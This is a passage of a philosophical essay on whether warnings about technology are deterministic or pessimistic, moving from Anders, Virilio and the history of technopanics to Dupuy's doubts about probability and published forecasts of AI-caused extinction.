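If the yearly chance of war stays at 1%, the chance of avoiding war is about 37% over a century and keeps shrinking towards zero. If the yearly chance starts at 1% but halves every 25 years, the chance of avoiding war never drops below about 69%, even though war remains possible every year. The charge of determinism fails against Anders, because he says that "daily repeated acts", and only those, can keep the danger off. The figures here are invented, but they show that such acts must reduce the danger over time, since surviving each year at the same risk is not enough.

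### Virilio on accidents

While Anders wrote about one weapon, Virilio (1932–2018), a French urbanist and cultural theorist, made a claim about every technology. His best-known statement of it appears in *Paul Virilio*, Dumoucel's interview for the magazine *Vice*: "The invention of the ship was also the invention of the shipwreck."

Virilio meant that the accident belongs to the invention as much as its purpose does, and that a society ought to study the two together. He wanted a museum of accidents. Read literally, his remark is a truism, since without ships there would be no shipwrecks. A shipwreck happens in one place, but as people connect more of the world through fast networks, failures can happen in many places at once. He expected this to lead to what he called the Integral Accident. Radical Philosophy's obituary, *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, describes the accident in his thought as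 the "inevitable and unimaginable" outcome of technical making. Its examples include the chemical release at Seveso and the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

Those disasters were regional, although fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders. Failures of computer networks fit the thesis better. Feenberg describes a small one in his history of the Minitel. In the summer of 1985, hundreds of thousands of people switching between chat services overloaded the French data network, and the crash also took banks and government agencies offline. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers around the world and grounded thousands of flights. Most affected organisations recovered within days or weeks.

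Virilio was right that connecting systems can create a kind of accident that did not exist before. Suppose that ten regional networks each have a 1% chance of breaking down in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten break down in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. If engineers connect them so that any breakdown spreads to the rest, that chance rises to nearly 10%. But engineers can also build barriers that stop a failure from spreading, so how far a breakdown travels depends partly on their decisions.

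The inference from ships to the world also has a gap. Some ships are almost certain to sink, because there are a great many ships and each has some chance of sinking every year. Shipowners and governments have greatly reduced the rate with load lines, radio and lifeboats, but some ships still sink. A single system that covers the world is only one case, so the same reasoning doesn't show that a global accident is almost certain.

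The charge of determinism is partly true of Virilio. He never argued that anyone had to invent the ship, so he was not a determinist about where technology comes from. But he claimed more than his argument supports where he treated the global accident as inevitable once the global system exists.

### Determinism without pessimism, and pessimism without determinism

None of these writers is a complete determinist. Oswald Spengler, the German who wrote *The Decline of the West*, comes much closer. In *Man and Technics* (1931) he wrote that the West's machine civilisation was heading for its end and that nothing could save it. He called optimism cowardice and told his readers to stay at their posts, like the Roman soldier at Pompeii who died because nobody had relieved him. Spengler thought that cultures have a natural lifespan and that the West would live out its own through technology, so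 even he is a technological determinist only in a loose sense. Still, he was both a determinist and a pessimist, and steps 2 and 5 of the charge fit him well.

Anders was a pessimist without being a determinist. He thought another Hiroshima probable and spent decades urging people to prevent it.

Feenberg is a cautious optimist who rejects determinism. He calls the prediction of an information age a "deterministic projection" of computerisation, and he thinks it was good that the prediction failed in France, because the public made something better out of the network than the planners had in mind. He is hopeful about what people can do with technology once they have a say in it.

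The American inventor Ray Kurzweil is both a determinist and an optimist. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argues that technological progress speeds up exponentially because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. He points out that the price of computation kept falling through two world wars and the Great Depression, and he predicts that the "singularity", when machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition, will come in 2045. Kurzweil treats the arrival of the technology as settled, but he also discusses its dangers and ways to guard against them, so he treats its safety as partly up to us.

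Kurzweil's law closely resembles Ellul's idea of self-augmentation. In both, each advance supplies the means for further advances, and the total grows geometrically without anyone directing it. They disagree about how this will affect people, since Ellul expected them to lose their freedom and Kurzweil expects them to live for centuries.

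## The charge of pessimism and the record of past warnings

Ellul and Kurzweil disagree so sharply about much the same process that a reader may naturally suspect the disagreement comes more from the two men than from the facts. People who make the charge of pessimism use this suspicion to argue that we can discount warnings about technology because they express temperament, interest or habit. Some say that the critic is gloomy by nature, others that the critic stands to gain from the alarm, and others that people have raised alarms about every new technology since the invention of writing and that the alarms came to nothing.

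### Mood and self-interest

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped start the AI boom of the 2010s, attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to disposition and mood, and his own worry about extinction to being "mildly depressed". It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who divides people worried about AI into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists". By opportunists he means chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and free software.

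Both arguments apply equally well to AI optimists. Andreessen invests in AI, so the regulation he opposes could cost him money. The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres attribute techno-optimism to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism. Bad motives, even if real, don't show that either optimism or pessimism about AI is false.

The motive behind a warning does not determine whether it is correct. Griffith Review's *Gutenberg babble* recalls a joke that internet enthusiasts liked to tell about critics of the internet. Socrates argued against writing, and we know this because Plato wrote it down. Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, praised hand-copying in a treatise of 1492 and then had it printed. But Socrates thought that writing would weaken memory, and Plato's written record of the argument doesn't show that Socrates was wrong.

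An expert's motives matter when we have to take their word. If Hinton would have worried about AI whether or not it was dangerous, his worry is not evidence that it is dangerous. We can ignore his mood when he gives an argument that others can check, but much of what experts offer is judgement that outsiders can't check. It is also unclear whether a low mood would make his judgement more or less reliable. In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported that mildly depressed students judged their control over a light more accurately than cheerful students, who overestimated it. Amelia Dev and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in 2022, so it gives us little reason to trust mildly depressed forecasters more.

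Critics' self-interest is easier to assess. Andreessen's accusation fits an executive who asks for licences better than it fits Hinton, who left Google the same month he signed the statement on extinction. The writer in Griffith Review thinks it essential to ask whether critics have confused the state of the world with the state of their own finances. He suspects something like this of James Marriott, a British columnist who makes his living by writing and predicts that the decline of reading will ruin civilisation.

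### The argument from past panics

The policy analyst Adam Thierer did much to popularise the word "technopanic". *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) uses it for an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to a new medium or technology, and discusses such reactions together with appeals to fear and the exaggeration of threats. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the idea to AI. It lists signs of the panic mentality, including religious language, allusions to *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and failure to mention the drawbacks of those controls. One of its examples is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who proposed in *Time* that governments be willing to bomb data centres that break an international ban.

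Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that calling a reaction a "technopanic" doesn't mean the technology is harmless. Their definition doesn't require the fear to be mistaken, so the public reaction to the Chernobyl disaster would qualify. Their signs of a technopanic are useful for spotting bad arguments, but Yudkowsky's forecast could still be right and his policy terrible, or the reverse.

The psychologist Amy Orben supports the argument from history better, because she explains why alarms might recur whether or not a technology does harm. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) starts with radio. Americans owned about 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema, and she compared many of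 them to alcoholics. People had worried about addiction to novels in the eighteenth century, and later worried about comics, television, video games and social media. Orben describes a cycle with four stages.

1. A technology spreads quickly, especially among children, and people link it to some social trend that already troubles them.
2. Politicians gain attention by taking up the worry, and ask scientists for answers.
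3. Scientists have no general theory of how such technologies affect people, so they start again with the crude question of whether the new one is harmful.
4. Evidence arrives too slowly to guide policy, and a newer technology attracts the worry instead.

Orben argues that technological determinism contributes to the first stage. People who think of technology as a force acting on society expect it to save or ruin everyone. In a 1998 survey she cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology was an autonomous force that nobody could stop. This gives some support to those who accuse pessimists of determinism, but it equally supports the same charge against enthusiasts.

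The cycle suggests a serious argument against heeding alarms. If a technology's popularity with the young is enough to cause alarm, and politicians and researchers then have reasons to sustain that alarm, it would arise for harmless and harmful technologies alike, and so would be almost no evidence that a technology is harmful.

Orben doesn't draw this conclusion herself. She thinks someone will eventually invent a harmful technology, if nobody has already, and she wants faster research and policies that governments can correct as they learn. Others go further. *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from the Washington think tank ITIF, introduces her work with a line about "generations of fear mongers". James Lewis argues in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that the panic over AI is the latest in a series that have all proved wrong,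 including those over famine, overpopulation and peak oil.

Lewis's list is less impressive on inspection. It includes a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. Lewis counts this as a failure because Covid-19 killed seven million, but that figure includes only the deaths governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, so the prediction was not far off.

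It is also hard to tell whether the older media panics were justified. In Orben's account, they usually end because people start worrying about something newer, not because evidence settles them. Nobody proved that the radio was harmless to the children of 1941. Socrates may even have been right that writing would weaken memory, since few people who own books learn long poems by heart, but most of us think the exchange was worth it. A reader commenting in the newsletter Transformer observes that we accept old technologies because we grew up with them, without anyone having decided that they were a good idea. Lists of past panics therefore mostly show that people stopped worrying, which doesn't establish whether they were wrong to worry.

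### A study of 88 alleged false alarms

Novels and television are also a narrow sample. People feared their effect on the character of the young, which is difficult to measure, rather than environmental damage. A more systematic test exists for warnings about chemicals, medicines and machines.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), looked for cases in which governments had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. They searched the literature, interviewed people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books by sceptics. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies or, if there were none, national reviews, and used journal articles as a last resort. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce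 the risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose the risk originally suspected.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Sceptics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
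| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm that led to regulation | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were about saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. The sceptics had chosen the 88 examples themselves, so finding only four false alarms among them weakens their case. An earlier request to industry for examples had produced no suitable ones.

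But the figure of four doesn't mean that 84 warnings were correct. Hansen and Tickner were studying excessive regulation, so they excluded the false scare about the MMR vaccine. To estimate how often alarms are mistaken, one would have to add such cases to the four. Not all eleven unregulated alarms were mistaken, however. One concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women.

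The 32 disputed cases could also change the result as evidence accumulates. For example, a 2024 review for the World Health Organization by Ken Karipidis and colleagues concluded that mobile phones probably don't cause brain tumours. Some of the 28 cases classed as real risks are debatable too, including monosodium glutamate, which the US food regulator regards as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published all 88 verdicts so that others could reassess them.

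We also can't use the 88 cases to estimate what share of all warnings are false, because they are not a random sample. The study's publisher, the European Environment Agency, selected in the opposite direction. Most of the 34 case studies in its collection concern warnings that people ignored, and the agency counts five as examples of precautionary action. Whether readers conclude that warnings tend to be right or wrong will naturally depend on whether they read that collection or a history of panics.

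The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can be reasonable. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. One of the soldiers died. No new strain of flu had ever appeared without a major epidemic following. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after reports of a rare nerve disease among the roughly 40 million people vaccinated.

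Hansen and Tickner think it isn't obvious, even in hindsight, that Ford was wrong to prepare. But his officials had not openly discussed one adviser's suggestion to make and store the vaccine until the danger was clearer. They also knew of a British experiment in which the virus gave only mild symptoms to four of six volunteers. Ford's officials could have taken the warning seriously without vaccinating anyone that year.

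### Heeded warnings and missing disasters

The record has a more basic fault, which better sampling can't repair. If people act on a warning and the action works, the disaster doesn't happen, and the warning later looks like a false one. (A prediction of this kind is self-defeating.)

Ozone is the clearest case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the gases and later phased them out. In a 1994 book, the American sceptic Joseph Bast and two co-authors treated the destruction of the ozone layer as a false scare, which is why it is among the 88 cases. Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk. We can be confident about this because scientists measured the damage over Antarctica and understand the chemistry.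 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues later simulated a world without the controls, in which about two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

The year-2000 bug is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong when the date changed. One hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. But countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also reported few serious failures. The bug was probably real, and some of the spending was probably unnecessary. The lack of failures doesn't show how much, because neither a repaired fault nor a harmless one would have caused a serious failure.

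The failure of past extinction warnings is no evidence that extinction is unlikely, because any civilisation that can look back on them has survived. If a hundred civilisations each built a machine with a 50% chance of destroying its makers, about fifty would survive, and a historian in any of them could truthfully write that all warnings of extinction had so far proved false. The historian could write the same if the machine had been perfectly safe. A civilisation's records can never include its own extinction, but they can include smaller disasters and near misses, which are some evidence about larger ones.

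James Lewis implicitly accepts this in the CSIS essay when he writes that nuclear weapons are the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. No such catastrophe is on record, and he rightly judges the danger by what thousands of warheads would do to cities. Someone worried about AI can ask him to examine AI in the same way. He might still conclude that AI is safe, but he would need reasons specific to AI.

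### How much an alarm should change an estimate

Suppose, then, that most alarms are false. How much one more alarm should worry us depends on how often critics raise alarms about technologies that do no grave harm, and Bayes' rule gives the answer. The figures here are invented. Let 5% of new technologies be gravely harmful (*H*). Critics raise an alarm (*A*) over 90% of the harmful ones and 40% of the others. Then

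P(*H* | *A*) = (0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95) = 0.045 ÷ 0.425 ≈ 0.106.

If 50 of a thousand technologies were gravely harmful, critics might warn of harm from 45 of them and from 380 of the other 950. Someone who accused these critics of pessimism could correctly say that nearly nine in ten of their warnings were false, but a warning would still raise the probability of grave harm from 5% to about 11%. The absence of a warning would also be informative, since only 5 of the 575 technologies that nobody warned about would be harmful, which is less than 1%.

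The result depends heavily on the 40% rate of alarm over harmless technologies. If critics raised an alarm over 90% of harmless technologies as well, an alarm would leave the probability at 5%, and the argument from past panics would succeed completely. If they did so over only 10%, an alarm would raise it to 32%. We can't estimate the rate from a list of failed alarms, because such a list leaves out the technologies that nobody feared. We would need to start from a list of inventions and count how many caused alarm.

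A critic who is gloomy about everything, or who profits from alarm, will warn about more harmless technologies, so each of that critic's warnings should count for less in this calculation. A critic's other warnings help show whether this applies. Hinton built neural networks for decades before he began to say that they might be dangerous, so he evidently doesn't object to every technology. Additional critics should raise the probability only if they judge independently. In the example, two independent warnings would raise it to about 21%, but it stays at 11% if the second critic merely repeats the first.

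An 11% probability of disaster is a reason to investigate but a poor reason to believe that disaster will occur. Suppose that a harmful technology would cost society 1,000 units, that an inquiry costing 40 units would prevent the harm half the time, and that a ban would always prevent it but cost 200 units in lost benefits. Before any alarm, when the probability of harm is 5%, the inquiry saves an average of 25 units, less than it costs. After an alarm, the inquiry saves about 53 units and is worthwhile, while the ban saves about 106 and is not. If the harm were ten times as great, even the ban would be worthwhile, with or without an alarm. The record of past critics would then hardly affect the decision, which would depend on whether the initial 5% estimate was sensible.

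### What a reasoned optimism or pessimism would have to show

Assessing one technology is a much smaller task than judging technology as a whole. In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher defines one such judgment, techno-optimism, as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails over the bad. He thinks that defending it requires an argument with four premises, all highly controversial.

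Just to meet the definition, an optimist needs a standard for what is good and bad, facts about how the world is going, a way to weigh the gains against the losses, and a reason to attribute the result to technology. A techno-pessimist needs the same things. Showing that people once panicked about the radio adds very little to either case.

Several criticisms of techno-optimism that Danaher discusses have counterparts for pessimism. One is that techno-optimism is irrational, which resembles the argument from temperament, applied to cheerful people. Another, the treadmill criticism, is that people soon get used to improvements and want more. People also get used to many losses, so a pessimist has to show that the harm she expects would last. Extinction meets this requirement because no one would survive to adapt. A third criticism is that technology is not enough to bring about the good by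 itself. It is usually not enough to cause disaster by itself either, as critics who accuse pessimists of determinism often point out.

Peter Königs, replying to Danaher, discusses a weaker definition of optimism that Danaher rejects, on which an optimist believes only that technology makes the world better. A world can get better and still not be good. This difference affects what counts as evidence against pessimists. Vaccines and cheap lighting are good evidence against the view that technology makes life worse, but not against the pessimism of Anders, who could have welcomed both and still feared that one weapon would end everything.

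Danaher concludes that strong techno-optimism is indefensible but that a modest version based on human agency may be defensible. Roughly, this modest optimist thinks that technology can help the good to prevail if people act to make that happen. A pessimist can take the matching position that the bad will prevail unless people act. The two might agree on every conditional forecast and disagree only about how likely people are to change course in time. The history of warnings contains some evidence about that likelihood. Governments agreed to limit ozone-destroying gases thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harmful, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

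## Whether unprecedented catastrophes can be given probabilities

The calculation of how much an alarm should worry us started from an invented figure, that 5% of new technologies are gravely harmful. Some critics of technology think that any such figure for the worst dangers would have to be invented. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher at the École Polytechnique and Stanford, is the most thorough of them. If he is right, calling a critic too pessimistic misses the point, because pessimistic and optimistic forecasters both mistakenly treat catastrophe as a risk whose size can be calculated.

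Dupuy's *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a paper he gave at Stanford in 2005, starts from a dilemma he takes from the German philosopher Hans Jonas. Modern technology can do so much damage that we have a duty to foresee its effects before we act. But the processes it sets off are too complex for us to foresee, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

### Risk, uncertainty and Savage's bets

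In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes independently distinguished risk from uncertainty. A risk has a probability that someone can in principle calculate from observed frequencies. In one of Knight's examples, a champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share of them will, so he can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Under uncertainty there are no such frequencies to use. Keynes later gave the examples of the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time, and wrote "We simply do not know." Economists now call this kind of uncertainty Knightian.

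In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage removed the distinction by redefining probability. For Savage, a probability describes a person's choices rather than a pattern in the world, so bets can measure it.

1. Choose any event, such as a war between two named countries before 2040, and offer someone a prize if it happens.
2. Offer her, as an alternative, the same prize if she draws a black ball from an urn of 100 balls, and tell her how many are black.
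3. Change the number of black balls until she doesn't mind which bet she has. If that number is 12, her probability for the war is 12%.

Savage proved that if a person's choices obey certain rules of consistency, exactly one set of probabilities fits those choices. She then chooses as if she were weighing the value of each outcome by its probability and picking the option with the highest total. The most important rule is the "sure-thing principle". If two options give the same result in some circumstance, that result should not affect the choice between them.

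This procedure doesn't require the event to have happened before. Dupuy complains that once an economist has filled a gap in the evidence with a "subjective" probability, the calculation is exactly the same as with an observed one. He thinks this is why risk economists can't see any real difference between preventing a known danger and taking precautions against a conjectural one.

### Ellsberg's urn

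In 1961, the American economist Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known challenge to Savage. In his example, an urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Four bets on the color of a ball drawn at random pay as follows.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| B | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| C | $100 | nothing | $100 |
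| D | nothing | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer A to B, and D to C. Let *b* be the probability they give to drawing a black ball. Preferring A to B means that 1/3 > *b*. C pays unless the ball is black, so preferring D to C means that 2/3 > 1 − *b*, or *b* > 1/3. No number satisfies both conditions, so these people aren't acting on any single probability for black. They choose the bet with known odds each time, which violates the sure-thing principle because the two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow.

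Howard Raiffa defended Savage with an argument about a coin toss. Suppose you take bet A if the coin lands heads and D if it lands tails. Whatever colour you draw, exactly one of those two bets pays, so you have an even chance of winning. The same is true if you take B on heads and C on tails. The two packages are therefore worth exactly the same, even though someone with the usual preferences would rather have A than B on heads, and D than C on tails. Ellsberg was not convinced. He reported that several thoughtful people, including Savage himself, kept to their choices even after seeing the conflict with Savage's rules.

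The example applies to technology if we replace the prize with a disaster. Suppose a regulator must permit one of two chemicals. She knows the first has a one in three chance of poisoning a river. The chance for the second is between zero and two in three, and her best guess is also one in three. Savage's theory implies that she should be indifferent between them. Many people would pay to avoid the second and would consider that reasonable caution.

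Followers of Savage are usually called Bayesians, because they revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Their general reply to critics like Dupuy is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. For example, a town might sit below an old dam of unique design. Moving everyone out would cost $2 million, and a collapse with people still there would cost $500 million. Moving is worth the money on average if the chance of collapse is above 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4%. If the council moves nobody because no one can give odds for an unprecedented collapse, it acts just as it would if it had put the chance below 0.4%.

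This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that declining to state the odds is neutral, but it proves less than Bayesians sometimes claim. The council's decision shows only whether it acted as if the probability was above or below 0.4%, and it might have decided on other grounds, such as a promise to the residents. Ellsberg's urn also shows that a person's choices may not fit any single probability.

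### Tipping points, feedback and future knowledge

Dupuy thinks the Bayesian treats every uncertainty as a gap in somebody's knowledge. He gives the example of a die roll, which follows physical laws. A being with unlimited powers of calculation could predict the result, but no amount of research would let us do so. Dupuy calls this uncertainty objective because it is a permanent part of our situation. A technological catastrophe is an even harder case, since it would happen only once, while a die can be rolled many times. He gives three arguments that the future of technology is uncertain in this deeper way.

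His first concerns ecosystems, which can withstand a lot of damage and then change abruptly at a threshold. Cost-benefit analysis shows almost no costs while the threshold is far away, and becomes meaningless close to it because no benefit could justify crossing it. The warning signs appear only when it is too late to act on them.

A Bayesian can calculate the risk of a catastrophe before any warning signs appear. Suppose a lake will collapse at some level of pollution between 0 and 100 units, and that every level is equally likely. If the lake is still healthy at 50 units, adding five more has a 10% chance of causing collapse. At 90 units, the chance is 50%. But these figures depend on the range we assumed for the threshold. If it could lie anywhere up to 1,000 units, adding five units at 50 has only about a 0.5% chance of causing collapse, and the lake's health at 50 units is very weak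 evidence about which range is right. A form of Dupuy's argument therefore survives, because the probability can be calculated but comes mostly from an assumption.

Ecosystems probably give more warning than he claims. Some recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold. In 2011 Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported that they had gradually added predatory bass to an American lake and found signs of the change in its food web more than a year in advance.

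Dupuy's second argument is that positive feedback in technical systems can let an early chance event decide a technology's direction. A small lead attracts investment and users, which enlarge the lead. The resulting direction is "perfectly contingent", he writes, but it looks like fate to people inside the system. This is close to what Hughes meant by momentum. It also makes Dupuy hard to class as a determinist, since he thinks a technology could easily have taken a different path and that nobody could have known beforehand which path it would take.

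Another urn starts with one red ball and one black one. We draw a ball, put it back with a second ball of the same colour, and repeat. After thousands of draws the share of red balls hardly changes, but if we run the whole experiment again it will probably settle at quite a different share. Nobody can predict the final share, but we can give exact probabilities for it, because every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Unpredictable outcomes can therefore have probabilities if we know the rule that produces them. For a real technology we mostly don't know the rule, so Dupuy's conclusion may hold even though his reason for it is insufficient.

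The third argument is that predictions that depend on future knowledge are logically impossible, because predicting the knowledge would mean already having it. Dupuy gives the example of a financial bubble. If everyone learned that the market would crash on a certain Friday, they would sell at once and cause the crash before then.

This rules out announcing a date but not a probability. Suppose everyone knows that a bubble has a 3% chance of bursting each month, and that shares will lose half their value when it does. Buyers will still hold the shares if prices rise by about 1.5% in each month without a crash, because that offsets the expected loss. The 3% estimate can therefore be public and remain accurate. Similarly, nobody can say today what an undiscovered method for controlling AI would consist of, but a research manager deciding how many people to hire has to judge how likely they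 are to find one.

### Objections to the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is governments' official doctrine for dangers that science has not yet established, but Dupuy thinks it belongs "in cold storage". In the version he quotes, a lack of scientific certainty must not delay effective and proportionate measures, at an economically acceptable cost, against a risk of grave and irreversible damage. He attributes this wording to the Maastricht treaty, but it comes from a French environmental law of 1995.

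He asks how anyone could tell which measures are proportionate to unknown damage. The principle also assumes that research will close the gap in knowledge, but research sometimes uncovers complications that leave decision-makers less sure. And it applies only where we know that we are uncertain. We may not know what we are missing, just as we don't notice the blind spot in our own vision.

A Bayesian framework can easily accommodate learning that increases uncertainty, though Dupuy says it can't. Suppose an official thinks there is a 95% chance that a chemical behaves simply and a 5% chance that it behaves in a complicated way. She puts the chance that it is dangerous at 1% in the first case and 50% in the second, which makes about 3.5% overall. If tests show that the chemical is of the complicated kind, her estimate rises to 50% and she is far less certain than she was. Dupuy's point about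 the blind spot is much harder to answer. A Bayesian spreads her probability over the possibilities she has thought of and can only reserve some for "something else", with no rule for deciding how much.

The objection Dupuy considers most important is that people fail to act because they don't believe in the catastrophe even when they know it is coming. The French philosopher Henri Bergson recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. Dupuy also cites an English researcher who found that communities tend to recognise a danger only to the extent that they think it has a solution. If Dupuy is right, better estimates would change little. His remedy is to regard the catastrophe as already fixed in the future and to judge the present by looking back from it.

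Zapata Clavería (2018), in *Miedo y riesgo tecnológico en el catastrofismo filosófico*, replies that if the experts are wrong to turn uncertainty into risk, this is a larger version of the same error, because it turns uncertainty into certainty. People who focus on one disaster may guard against something that would never have happened and miss others that will. He accepts that probabilities are a limited tool under uncertainty, but argues that they help people make better-informed decisions by keeping several possible outcomes in view. The reply is persuasive up to a point, since a city that plans for a flood at 5% and a fire at 2% has at least considered both.

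### Moral luck and changing values

Dupuy takes another argument against using probabilities as a guide from the British philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of "moral luck". If two-thirds of the balls in an urn are black, betting on black is the right choice even if you then draw a white ball. Moral judgement, however, also depends on the outcome. If a man drives home drunk and skids over a pedestrian crossing, we judge him much more harshly if he kills a child than if the crossing was empty, although he made the same decision in both cases. In Williams's main example, a painter named after Gauguin abandons his family for Tahiti, and only his later success or failure as an artist can settle whether he was justified. Dupuy thinks humanity has made the same kind of choice with technology, and that only the outcome can settle whether it was justified.

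The Bayesian can accept all of this as an account of blame, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do, because the driver has to choose whether to pick up his keys before he knows who will be on the crossing. He can know that driving drunk makes a death more likely, which is a large part of why we condemn him even when nobody is hurt. The analogy also weakens for the worst outcomes, because nobody would be left to pass judgement if technology killed everyone.

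In his writing on nanotechnology, Dupuy adds that technology can change the values by which people would judge its results. A 2002 report for the US National Science Foundation suggested that wholly new ethical principles might govern matters such as brain implants and the role of robots in society. If so, we can't tell whether to count some future developments as harms or benefits. Dupuy challenges Bayesians to assign probabilities to systems of values.

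A Bayesian could try to average over how our descendants might value implants. If there is a 70% chance that they will value them at plus 10 and a 30% chance that they will value them at minus 20, the average is plus 1. But this average can't justify adopting the implants if the implants themselves produce the approval. A device that made everybody glad to have it would almost certainly win approval, and this would be no reason to install it. Dupuy has found a real difficulty, though it affects the values in the calculation more than the probabilities. Refusing to calculate doesn't remove the difficulty, since a society that rejects implants also shapes what its grandchildren will want. People can probably do no better than judge by the values they have now, including their hopes for what later generations will care about.

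There is some disagreement even about extinction, which looks like the easy case because it would leave nobody with altered values. In their review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe one that proposes humanoid robots as "heirs" to carry on what is best in our species.

### Estimates of extinction from AI

Extinction caused by AI fits Dupuy's description closely. It has never happened, it could happen only once, and it depends on inventions that nobody has made yet. People nevertheless regularly estimate its probability, often under the name "p(doom)".

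The most elaborate attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, held in 2022. According to Rose Hadshar's summary, 169 forecasters took part in four stages of forecasting and discussion from June to October, just before the release of ChatGPT. About half were experts on subjects such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The rest were "superforecasters", whom the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* defines by their record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers offered money for good forecasts and for persuading others. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so they also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

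The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within the groups. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers had hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce agreement. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

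Savage's theory allows consistent forecasters to disagree even after seeing the same evidence. Suppose one forecaster starts at 0.1% and another at 20%, and both agree that a new finding is three times as likely if AI will kill everyone as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the first should move to 0.3% and the second to about 43%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet they are further apart in percentage points than before. Consistent forecasters are guaranteed to agree only if the evidence is strong enough to outweigh their starting points, and for AI extinction it isn't.

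The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the dangers of AI since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an account in the Hungarian business press, reports that researchers gave a median probability of 10% that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

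This isn't directly comparable with the tournament, which covered only extinction by a set date. For the survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading journals and conferences, and about 10% answered. Depending on what the other 90% think, the share of invited researchers who would give at least 10% could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Those are extreme limits, since people who answer surveys usually have something in common with people who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that people have underrated the survey because they misunderstand its method. The survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Answers also depend on wording. The same researchers gave a median date of 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

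The estimates depend even more on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending a discussion of the subject at Harvard an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their median answer fell between 40% and 60%.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
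| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | 5% |
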